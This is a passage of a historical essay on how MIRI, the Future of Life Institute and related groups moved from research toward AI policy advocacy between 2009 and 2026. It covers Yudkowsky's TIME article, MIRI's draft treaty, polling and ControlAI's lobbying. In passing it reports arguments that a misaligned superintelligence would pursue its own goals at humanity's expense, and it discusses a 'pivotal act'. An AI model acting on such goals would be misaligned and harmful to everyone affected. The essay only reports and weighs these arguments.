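He called this problem sign uncertainty, because the effect of success might be positive or negative. If a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that it does 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. A funder comparing grants by cost per unit will therefore reject many projects that are more likely to help than to harm.

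Muehlhauser wrote that he faced this uncertainty more often with governance grants than with technical alignment grants. It is doubtful that the technical grants were safer. The grants include $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, which he classed as supporting both governance and technical work, and many people in alignment now think OpenAI made the AI race worse. Caution about unintended harm was reasonable, but it was applied more to laws than to AI labs.

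He also had an example of policy success without campaigning. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Ash Carter, who co-wrote it, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus among their colleagues in three or four weeks. The resulting programme eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. A funder with this example in mind will pay for experts who can brief a senator at the right moment, and will see little need for a movement. But the senators Carter briefed already feared loose nuclear weapons, and no senator in 2020 had a comparable fear of superintelligence.

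### Letters, weapons and the European Union

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed, including many leading AI researchers. The letter was advocacy aimed at scientists and did not call for any laws, although the accompanying list of research priorities included legal and policy questions.

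The conference quickly brought in money. Elon Musk gave $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute distributed as research grants. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, its staff had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments, but they paused that work when they heard about the conference, and attended it. Open Philanthropy's first grant on the 2020 list went to the Institute later that year.

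Six months after the first letter, the Institute published another, this one asking governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. In 2017 the Institute helped produce *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt people down, and showed it to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva. This was policy advocacy, but it concerned weapons that people might deliberately use to kill, and it had not produced a treaty by the end of 2022.

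On more advanced AI, the Institute preferred statements of principle. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI safety*), where participants agreed on 23 principles. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that superintelligence should serve the common good. The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but the endorsement was not binding.

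The Institute's most practical work on AI law came in 2021, in Brussels. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act that set rules for particular uses, such as hiring or policing, but barely addressed systems that can do many things. The Institute's staff urged lawmakers to cover these general-purpose systems too, and the final Act does. ChatGPT had made the omission obvious by the time the Act passed, so the Institute probably deserves only part of the credit. But it had found the gap more than a year before most politicians had heard of such systems, and other people worried about AI could have done similar work.

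### Carrick Flynn's run for Congress

In 2022 Flynn, who co-wrote both the Oxford paper and the proposal on chips, ran in the Democratic primary for a new U.S. House seat in Oregon. Many effective altruists supported him enthusiastically. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics and hardly mentioned AI.

Protect Our Future, a political committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to help Flynn, an unusually large sum for a House primary. On 17 May Flynn came second with about 18 per cent of the vote, against 37 per cent for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. The committee had spent more than $750 for each of his roughly 13,000 votes. His rivals attacked the outside money, and local reporters noted that he had previously taken little part in Oregon politics.

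Effective altruists who discussed the defeat drew mostly practical lessons, such as supporting candidates with local records, winning endorsements before buying advertisements, and not depending on one conspicuous donor. Any experienced campaign manager could have taught them these lessons, so the defeat illustrates the shortage of political skill that critics describe. It is very little evidence of public attitudes to AI, because nobody asked Oregon's voters about AI.

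Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The movement therefore lost its biggest political donor just as AI policy gained a large audience.

| Date | Work | Group | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Paper on arms control and the intelligence explosion | Singularity Institute | Research |
| 2011 | Comparison of AI and nuclear treaties | Singularity Institute and a future Oxford researcher | Research |
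| 2013 | Mathematical model of an AI race | Oxford and MIRI | Research |
| 2014 | Survey that favours regulation | Former MIRI researcher and a Louisville professor | Research |
| January 2015 | Open letter on beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | Advocacy, to scientists |
| July 2015 | Open letter against autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute | Advocacy, to governments |
| 2015 | Studies of Asilomar and Szilárd | MIRI | Research |
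| 2016 | First version of the paper on superintelligence policy | Oxford | Research |
| 2017 | Asilomar principles | Future of Life Institute | Advocacy, mainly to scientists |
| 2018 | Report on malicious uses of AI | Oxford, Cambridge and others | Research, with advice to governments |
| 2019 | CSET opens | Georgetown University | Research, with advice to governments |
| 2021 | Proposals on the European AI Act | Future of Life Institute | Advocacy, to lawmakers |
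| 2022 | Flynn's campaign | Flynn and effective altruists | Electoral politics |

### Did groups outside LessWrong move earlier?

If the LessWrong norm caused the delay, we would expect organisations that worried about AI but did not have the norm to have acted sooner. The obvious candidates are the Future of Life Institute and the groups at Oxford and Cambridge.

The prediction fails for research. The Singularity Institute published first, in 2009, and the universities followed. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute dates from 2005 but had no dedicated AI policy centre until 2015, when it set one up with Cambridge, using money from Musk and Open Philanthropy that came through the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 the Oxford institute used a large AI conference to connect new research in the field to the centre's policy work, and Bostrom began to study what the safety community could do if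 AGI arrived soon (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn helped to found in 2012, worked on many dangers besides AI. Its best-known early contribution to AI policy was the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which its researchers led jointly with Oxford's.

Staff at both university groups advised officials and gave evidence when asked, as academics usually do, but neither group campaigned. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, Dafoe said that work on AI strategy had reached roughly the stage technical safety had been at two years earlier, and that much of the thinking was not yet public. He wanted people to work on policy engagement, outreach and the media. But when someone asked whether humanity should simply not build a technology with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, he replied that it might also cure diseases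 such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping progress was "politically infeasible".

Dafoe's answer is good evidence against blaming the slogan. He was a political scientist who studied the causes of war, yet he reached the same conclusion about stopping AI as Yudkowsky, who had distrusted politics since before 2002. Dafoe said that graduate students in his field took the danger seriously but that the discipline gave little support to work on the future.

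The Future of Life Institute fits the critics' prediction better. It had no ban on political subjects, and its founders enjoyed publicity. It lobbied for a weapons ban within about sixteen months of its founding and for changes to European AI law in 2021, two years before MIRI made halting AI its policy goal. Yet it began campaigning on the danger that worried the community most, the most powerful AI systems, at about the same time as everyone else. It first asked governments to restrict those systems in March 2023, when it published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training them.

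The difference may be that the weapons campaign had a forum, allies and a clear demand. Diplomats at the United Nations were already discussing autonomous weapons, other organisations had formed a coalition against them, and anybody could understand what a ban would prohibit. Superintelligence had no such forum or allies, and there was no obvious clause to put in a treaty. This supports the defenders, who say that people worried about AI lacked a proposal and an audience. It doesn't excuse the shortage of people preparing a proposal, because the Institute showed that such work was possible when it examined the European bill.

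The groups also overlapped, which makes the comparison less clean. Oxford's institute had sponsored Overcoming Bias when the blog began. Tallinn gave money to MIRI and helped found the other two organisations. In a survey of research questions from around the time of its first letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged Muehlhauser's list of strategic projects, the technical agenda by Soares and MIRI, and a joint MIRI and Oxford workshop. Grace was among the many people who gave feedback on the survey. Ideas such as the sudden takeoff or the uselessness of a ban could spread between these groups without a rule about forum posts. If the other organisations had picked up the community's expectations, their similar timing would be a sign of the community's influence and would not prove that its attitudes were harmless.

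### The missing evidence

Published work gives a lopsided picture because research produces papers, while conversations with officials usually leave no record. There was probably more quiet advocacy before 2023 than anyone can now count. Projects that nobody started are even harder to trace. Farquhar's totals end in 2017, and Open Philanthropy published the grants it made but not the ones it refused.

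The most useful evidence would be a list of applicants whom funders rejected. If funders turned down capable people who wanted to lobby for AI laws in 2016 or 2018, the critics are right that the field lost some advocates because of attitudes at the top. If nobody applied, the shortage began earlier, with the people the community attracted and what it taught them to admire. MIRI's internal strategy papers from 2010 to 2020 could show whether its leaders ever considered advocacy and, if so, why they rejected it. The 2013 conversation is a rare public example of a strategy discussion, and it records a choice between kinds of research, with lobbying apparently not considered.

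Researchers could already compare lobbying spending by MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and similar groups year by year, because American charities report it to the tax authorities. Interviews would be harder to interpret, since people who now campaign for AI laws may remember their earlier reluctance as a mistake, or as more principled than it was. Emails and applications written at the time would be better evidence, especially from people who considered working on AI policy before 2020 and chose something else.

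## What turned MIRI and others towards policy between 2020 and 2024

MIRI held most of its strategy debates in private, but it announced each change of course and gave reasons. In December 2020 it gave up its main research programme and did not mention politics as an alternative. By January 2024 it ranked politics above research. The reasons it gave are some of the best evidence of why it had stayed out of politics before.

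### The failed research push

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a more practical programme and kept most of the work secret. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He had hoped to find a new way of building AI that people could align from the start, without relying on gradient descent. Companies use gradient descent to train large models by adjusting their internal numbers a little at a time to reduce errors. Soares did not know whether his team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, but he thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before someone built human-level AI.

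In 2020, MIRI listed three options for what to do next, all of them research. It could house several different research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the failed programme into later plans. MIRI had the money to try something else. Donors had given it about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and it felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. A lack of money may explain why the Singularity Institute did not lobby in 2005, but it does not explain why MIRI left policy off this list.

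### Why Yudkowsky rejected a campaign in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. When one guest asked whether his pessimism was mainly about technical or social problems, he said technical. Even if a few AI projects or major governments cooperated, he expected someone else to build a dangerous AI between three months and two years later, unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars to prevent it.

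The guest replied that this sounded like a social problem, because humanity was failing to agree not to build the machine. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he had already ruled out the political solution. He answered that he had written fiction about a world that stopped progress in its computer industry, but that Earth would never do that.

Another guest asked about making the public so afraid of AI research that every project became difficult. Yudkowsky thought this might gain a few months or two years but lose a great deal of goodwill, and he questioned the point of a delay if everyone still died at the end. He thought that if somebody did find a way to align AI, public fear might prevent anyone from using it. He also expected frightened people to want a government project, and called government "much more hopeless and much harder to improve upon than Deepmind".

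A guest pointed out that public hostility had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the hostility had driven the science abroad and ruled out good uses along with bad ones. He imagined officials using fear of AI to argue that their own country must build it first. He said the strategy lacked a "visualized victorious endgame", but did not reject it outright.

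Critch persuaded Yudkowsky to qualify his pessimism about cooperation before publication, arguing that people who think cooperation is impossible will not try it, so the pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky added a preface saying that some leading AI developers would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that a world that ended a year later was still better than one that ended immediately.

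Eliezer Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should do whatever slightly improved its chances without expecting to succeed. He measured improvement by the proportional increase in the odds of survival, so doubling a chance of one in a million counted about as much as doubling a chance of one in a thousand. He still said the problem was not primarily social or political.

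In October 2022 Soares drew a pessimistic lesson from the pandemic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Some people hoped that governments would behave better once effective altruists had become senior advisers. Soares had some sympathy for this hope, but asked why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021. A few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, both of MIRI's leading thinkers expected politics to fail.

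### What the *TIME* article asked for

On 29 March 2023 *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter from the week before, because he thought the six-month pause it proposed was too little.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI, track every such chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computing. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He was asking governments to adopt this as a policy and did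 not call for an attack on any existing building.

Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes drew the most attention, and they answered his earlier objection to a ban. In 2008 he had classed a ban as a unanimous strategy, which a single defector can defeat. A ban backed by a coalition of states prepared to destroy the defector's computers is a majoritarian strategy, which needs only enough powerful members. In the 2021 chat he had named governments willing to start nuclear wars as the one exception to his pessimism, and in 2023 he asked governments to take that position.

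He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, so he also hoped people would use the delay to make humans more intelligent, by genetic or other means, and that the enhanced humans would solve it. He would have exempted AI trained only on biological data from the moratorium, since it might help with that work. A long enough moratorium would also remove his 2008 objection that AI might arrive before the enhanced humans did.

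Yudkowsky still thought governments were very unlikely to agree. He wrote the article because friends had told him that people outside the technology industry often thought perhaps nobody should build such machines. He had assumed the idea had no popular support, and admitted that he might have been wrong. He had been telling people for over twenty years that politics was hopeless, yet his opinion of the public seems to have come largely from talking to people in and around Silicon Valley.

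When an interviewer asked why he did not wait until AI was more obviously dangerous, he said that nobody could predict what the next model would do. By the time the danger was more obvious, companies might also have built current models into so many products that a halt would be harder to impose. Machines had begun to surprise people, and Hibbard had expected such surprise to create the political drive for regulation.

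### The extinction statement and the Senate forum

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did the most to develop modern AI.

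The statement did not ask for a law or a pause. This made it weak as policy advocacy, but it allowed people who ran AI companies to sign it alongside people who wanted those companies to stop. Anyone who wanted to discuss extinction with an official could now cite the field's most respected scientists and the companies themselves, without first having to prove that the subject was respectable.

That December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Senate leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators from both parties had invited sixteen people, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. Schumer first asked them for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. His question did not commit him to any policy, but Bourgon said that MIRI would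 not have predicted such interest at the beginning of the year.

### MIRI's own explanation

Bourgon set out MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. The first priority was to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. The second was to explain the danger to a wide audience. Research was the third, although MIRI still wanted to continue it (MIRI, 2024).

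| Years | MIRI's main work | People it mainly tried to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field to start well | Mathematicians and other technical researchers |
| 2017–2020 | More practical alignment research, mostly secret | Few people outside MIRI |
| 2021–2022 | Searching for a better plan and writing up its views | Other people working on AI risk |
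| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication | Policymakers, AI researchers and the public |

Bourgon wrote that the difficulties of enacting and enforcing a treaty were so obvious that, until recently, MIRI had "much more hope" in a solution that depended on alignment. MIRI then became less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about persuading people, because the public and policymakers had taken its arguments better than it expected. MIRI also said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was nine years to human-level AI, though one estimated 52.

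MIRI said that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. On that view, a modest shift in either estimate could change which approach MIRI favored, even if no one became optimistic about governments.

The dates suggest that the second change was the trigger. MIRI had lost most of its hope in its own research by December 2020, and it spent more than two years looking for other research to do. After the public became interested, it changed course within months. This supports the defenders' claim that policy work had lacked an audience. But MIRI had made little effort to find out. By Bourgon's account, it had mostly addressed people who might do technical work, so it could not have learned much about how voters or senators would react. Nobody knows how an article like the one in *TIME* would have been received in 2016.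 Readers who had never used a capable chatbot might have ignored it, or they might have responded as reasonably as Grace's Uber drivers.

A commenter who had argued for a similar course in 2011, and at various times since, gave another account. They recalled that the main disagreement then was that MIRI was too confident it could quickly solve both alignment and the problem of building a powerful AI. This fits what Yudkowsky said in 2008 and 2013. The account is one person's memory, but that person argued for government action at the time and lost.

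The same commenter thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. They put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about half, and the chance of losing it anyway if alignment succeeded at about half. They considered the combined risk, about three in four, more than enough to justify a pause. People can thus support a halt without sharing MIRI's near-certainty, and a campaign that depends on that certainty could lose credibility if alignment research appears to go well for a few years.

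### Which of the old attitudes survived

MIRI did not blame the slogan about politics in its explanation. Bourgon did not say that MIRI had avoided policy to protect its reasoning, and Yudkowsky's reasons in 2021 were about enforcement, public fear and bad government. People do not always mention habits they take for granted, so the slogan may still have made some options harder to think of. It may also have mattered more to LessWrong's readers than to MIRI's leaders. Its remaining influence at MIRI is an insistence on candour. Bourgon wanted to tell the public MIRI's actual views, including its belief that extinction was the likely result, and thought honesty was a good default even in political work.

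MIRI kept most of its distrust of government, but it asks governments to stop a technology, which requires much less skill than guiding one. Bourgon acknowledged that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume, the same objection Yudkowsky raised to a Friendliness law in 2001. MIRI wants to avoid needing that judgement for as long as possible. Soares proposed that researchers stop building AI from scratch and instead work on improving human minds or copying them into computers, partly because officials could recognise success more easily.

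A MIRI staff member commented on the strategy that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they dropped the premise that alignment would not be solved in time. They also worried that if campaigners talked mostly about bad people using AI, officials might conclude that good people should get it first, which would start a race. Yudkowsky had feared the same thing in 2021, but by 2024 MIRI had decided it could reduce this risk by choosing its message carefully.

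MIRI no longer expects its own team to build the decisive AI, but it still believes that the first superintelligent machine would decide everyone's future. That belief used to be a reason to finish first, but because MIRI also believes that nobody knows how to control such a machine, it is now a reason to stop everyone from building one. In a reply to another reader, apparently the same staff member said that if people could safely use a powerful AI for a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. The staff member would not want to reduce that plan's chances to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters. On this view, a pivotal act would still be the better plan if somebody could carry it out.

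MIRI became more hopeful about the effect of accidents than Soares had been in 2022. In 2024 Bourgon argued for laying the groundwork for policy in advance, partly because a major AI disaster might happen. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. This argument for preparing early resembles Friedman's advice to have ideas ready for a crisis, and it would have been just as good a reason to start in 2016.

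### People who had other reasons

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research, dissented in a footnote to the strategy. She supported a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She also expected that, over the next one to three years, persuading AI companies and scientific advisers would achieve more than seeking major laws.

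Others had moved before MIRI. A commenter on Soares's essay in October 2022 reported that effective altruism conferences already drew far more people interested in AI policy than in pandemic policy. People in AI policy often told the commenter they were hopeful because governments already knew how to do what these advocates wanted. American officials were already restricting technology exports to China, for example, and many senators wanted to break up large technology companies. Some academics said the natural course was to join AI ethics campaigners in seeking harsh regulation, because rules that destroyed the expectation of large profits would also destroy much of the investment in AI. These people expected less from a treaty and more from ordinary government, so they did not need to lose hope in alignment before turning to policy.

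Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom had belonged to the early AI-risk community, turned to policy for other reasons. Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he changed his mind as language models improved. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio cut his estimate of the time left to between 5 and 20 years. Like much of the public, they were persuaded by what the machines could do, and they went to governments within months of being persuaded. MIRI had expected machines like these for two decades, so it cannot give the same reason for waiting.

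The change also had critics who thought MIRI was giving up too soon. One reader of the strategy guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and did not think their failure proved much. Another, commenting on the copy MIRI posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. A staff member might answer the first critic that MIRI did not think there was enough time left to find out whether more attempts would succeed.

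### The draft treaty and MIRI since 2024

In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team to work on the details of regulation. It started with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year. The tasks Stewart listed for the team included finding weaknesses in AI companies' voluntary safety policies and answering requests for comment from American, European and United Nations bodies. MIRI was hiring people to write the kind of enforceable rule that Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to produce in 2003. Because the law limits lobbying by charities, MIRI worked with other organisations that were freer to campaign.

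Outsiders saw little of this at first. In December 2024 MIRI reported that it had spent the year hiring and training, and a reader complained that the report contained barely any details of its work. MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, and it held $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund a campaign. It had some reason to hope so, because its new case was easier to explain than its old research.

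The campaign's main product was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that companies grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose what it will want. They argue that a machine much more capable than its makers, with goals slightly different from the intended ones, would then pursue those goals at humanity's expense. They say nobody is close to achieving alignment with current methods, though they do not claim it is impossible. They propose the remedy from *TIME*, with monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips.

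Two months later, members of the governance team published a draft international agreement for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and place runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. It would also require anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors can monitor. The two kinds of limit are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so someone secretly running that many at full speed could break the supervision rules in about a week, but would need two years to train a model large enough to be banned.

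The draft's ban begins at a tenth of the European AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, a level that many models already on sale exceeded. The thresholds are strict because algorithms keep improving, so a limit that was safe in 2025 might not be safe later. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research could make the limits on chips useless. This restriction is the hardest part to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on. The draft provides the kind of specific rule Yudkowsky had asked for, but it still faces the problem he raised of states that refuse to join.

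In 2025, MIRI held its first formal fundraiser since 2019, asking donors to fund a halt to the research it had been founded to speed up. In the discussion of the appeal (MIRI, 2025), one employee, speaking only personally, said the book felt like a clear success. The employee also called MIRI's failed research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. At least some of MIRI's staff, then, do not think it should have changed its plan earlier.

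## How the public and governments responded once asked

MIRI began asking governments for a halt in 2023, and other groups soon sent staff to brief politicians one at a time. Distrust of voters and governments had helped keep the early AI-risk community out of politics, and the results make it possible to check whether that distrust was justified.

The early texts contain four predictions specific enough to check against what happened. Some members of the SL4 list thought most Americans were too ignorant to be trusted with the subject, and Yudkowsky later added that a frightened public would demand the wrong remedies. He expected legislators to misunderstand the problem, and he doubted that anyone could write a rule that was both enforceable and useful. He also thought the best researchers would protect people better than a committee.

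### Worry without panic

American polls have found broad support for caution since 2023. In July of that year, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI laws, found that 72 per cent wanted AI development to slow down and 8 per cent wanted it to speed up. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 51 per cent of the public would support a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. Yet most people in the same survey worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

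*Cheat Sheet*, a handout for volunteers who lobby legislators, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI needs rules. Someone who wants a privacy law and someone who wants a worldwide ban would both have agreed, so the figure is nearly useless for judging which rules people want.

By spring 2026 AI had become unpopular. In an NBC News poll described in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI's net rating (positive views minus negative ones) was worse than that of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Fear of extinction was still a minor part of this. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group.

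Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* persuaded some readers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that surveys people on how warnings about AI affect them, tested the article, and a member of the group called its numbers "pretty good". A television producer in Baltimore told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across the article, and he now runs a charity that warns the public about extinction. But the Observatory wants such warnings to work, and a survey taken soon after reading measures first impressions and can't show whether anyone changed their vote.

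On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a twenty-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Many people on social media cheered it, apparently because they disliked rich executives. A few weeks earlier, a march on Anthropic's office had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One alleged attacker and a small march do not amount to a public panic, though anyone who had argued for keeping quiet about AI risk could fairly cite the attack.

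In 2021 Yudkowsky feared in particular that frightened voters would want a government AI project. Calls for one have come mainly from officials and advisers who worry about China. Voters have shown more interest in what is being built near them. Several places voted on data centres on 3 November 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that most voters opposed them, largely over electricity bills and noise.

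The prediction of panic was wrong, but campaigners face a public that cares about other things. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that campaigners should ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and children's safety, because those people will turn up. He said their worries about these issues don't "mean that they don't believe in Skynet" (the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films). The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks such an alliance would drop extinction from its demands and squander the field's reputation for expertise. McCoy has the better argument about turnout, but Leicht is probably right that a coalition would drop extinction, because its members rank it last.

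### What politicians did after a briefing

ControlAI, a British campaign group, started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff wrote to politicians, asked for a meeting, explained the risk of extinction, and asked them to sign a pledge. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5 per cent signed.

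lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, written with a colleague, compares the campaign with eight others. The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that has signed up 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's total works out at 94 a year. But Zero Hour's figure covers only Westminster, and on that basis ControlAI gained about 70 a year, which is still faster. It also started with a stranger subject, since Parliament had already passed a climate law before Zero Hour existed.

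These figures have weaknesses. lgonza belongs to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, as the post states, and ControlAI commented on the draft. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The pledge also commits its signatories to fairly little. It refers to the warnings of scientists and company heads, states that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but it does not commit them to a particular law.

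The signatories came from more than one wing of politics, and not all of them were unusually keen on technology. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the people García Martínez briefed up to May 2025 as a cross-party group, with just over a third from the Commons and a similar share from the Lords. Some signatories later took further action. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment, with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

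In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark testified at the parliamentary hearings that followed, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The Canadian pledge asks for more than the British one: an international agreement to prohibit superintelligent AI, with a means of checking that countries comply. Fewer politicians had signed it, but ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one MP who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs.

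American politicians had heard much less from campaigners by the start of 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong user's analysis, used one language model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. The models found about 20 members who took AGI seriously, and no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

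The post names 21 members of Congress, ten from each party and the independent Bernie Sanders. Going by its descriptions, seven of them (six Republicans and one Democrat) treat AGI mainly or only as a race with China. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said, "If we fall behind China in the AI race ..." The other fourteen showed at least some concern about safety. Yudkowsky had feared in 2021 that officials who believed in powerful AI would conclude that their own country must build it first, as a third of this group did.

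The method is crude, because scores from a language model are noisy and the author spot-checked only some of them. A commenter who works in policy pointed out that members of Congress can express alarm in public and then vote against every AI bill. LessWrong's moderators did not put the post on the front page, and the post's author advised a reader who wanted a wide audience there to lean away from political posts. The forum's old rule about politics still had some force in January 2026, even for a study of which members of Congress believed the forum's central claim.

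One of the 21 is Brad Sherman, who has been interested in the subject since the 2000s. Another, Bill Foster, is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s. Don Beyer, who is 75, is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. At a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a LessWrong post about the same hearing, praises the questions but criticizes the obsession with beating China.

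This record is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that legislators could not grasp the problem. Most had not thought about it, but many of those who attended a single meeting accepted the main point, and a few had already reached it on their own. Understanding the danger did not determine what they wanted to do about it.

### Rules that officials can enforce

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. Legislators have since produced several, although most require much less than Yudkowsky would have wanted.

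| Text | Systems covered | Main duties or powers | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut down, outside audits, no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents | In force |
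| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Largest developers' most powerful models | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission may demand documents, test models, impose fines and order a recall | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Pause until a new department writes safety rules, permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee |

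SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States. It would have allowed California's attorney general to sue a company whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models by their size and cost, so it might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. Three months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones but was trained with roughly a thirtieth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. Newsom's objection was therefore a good one, but it was also a reason to lower the threshold, which he did not ask for.

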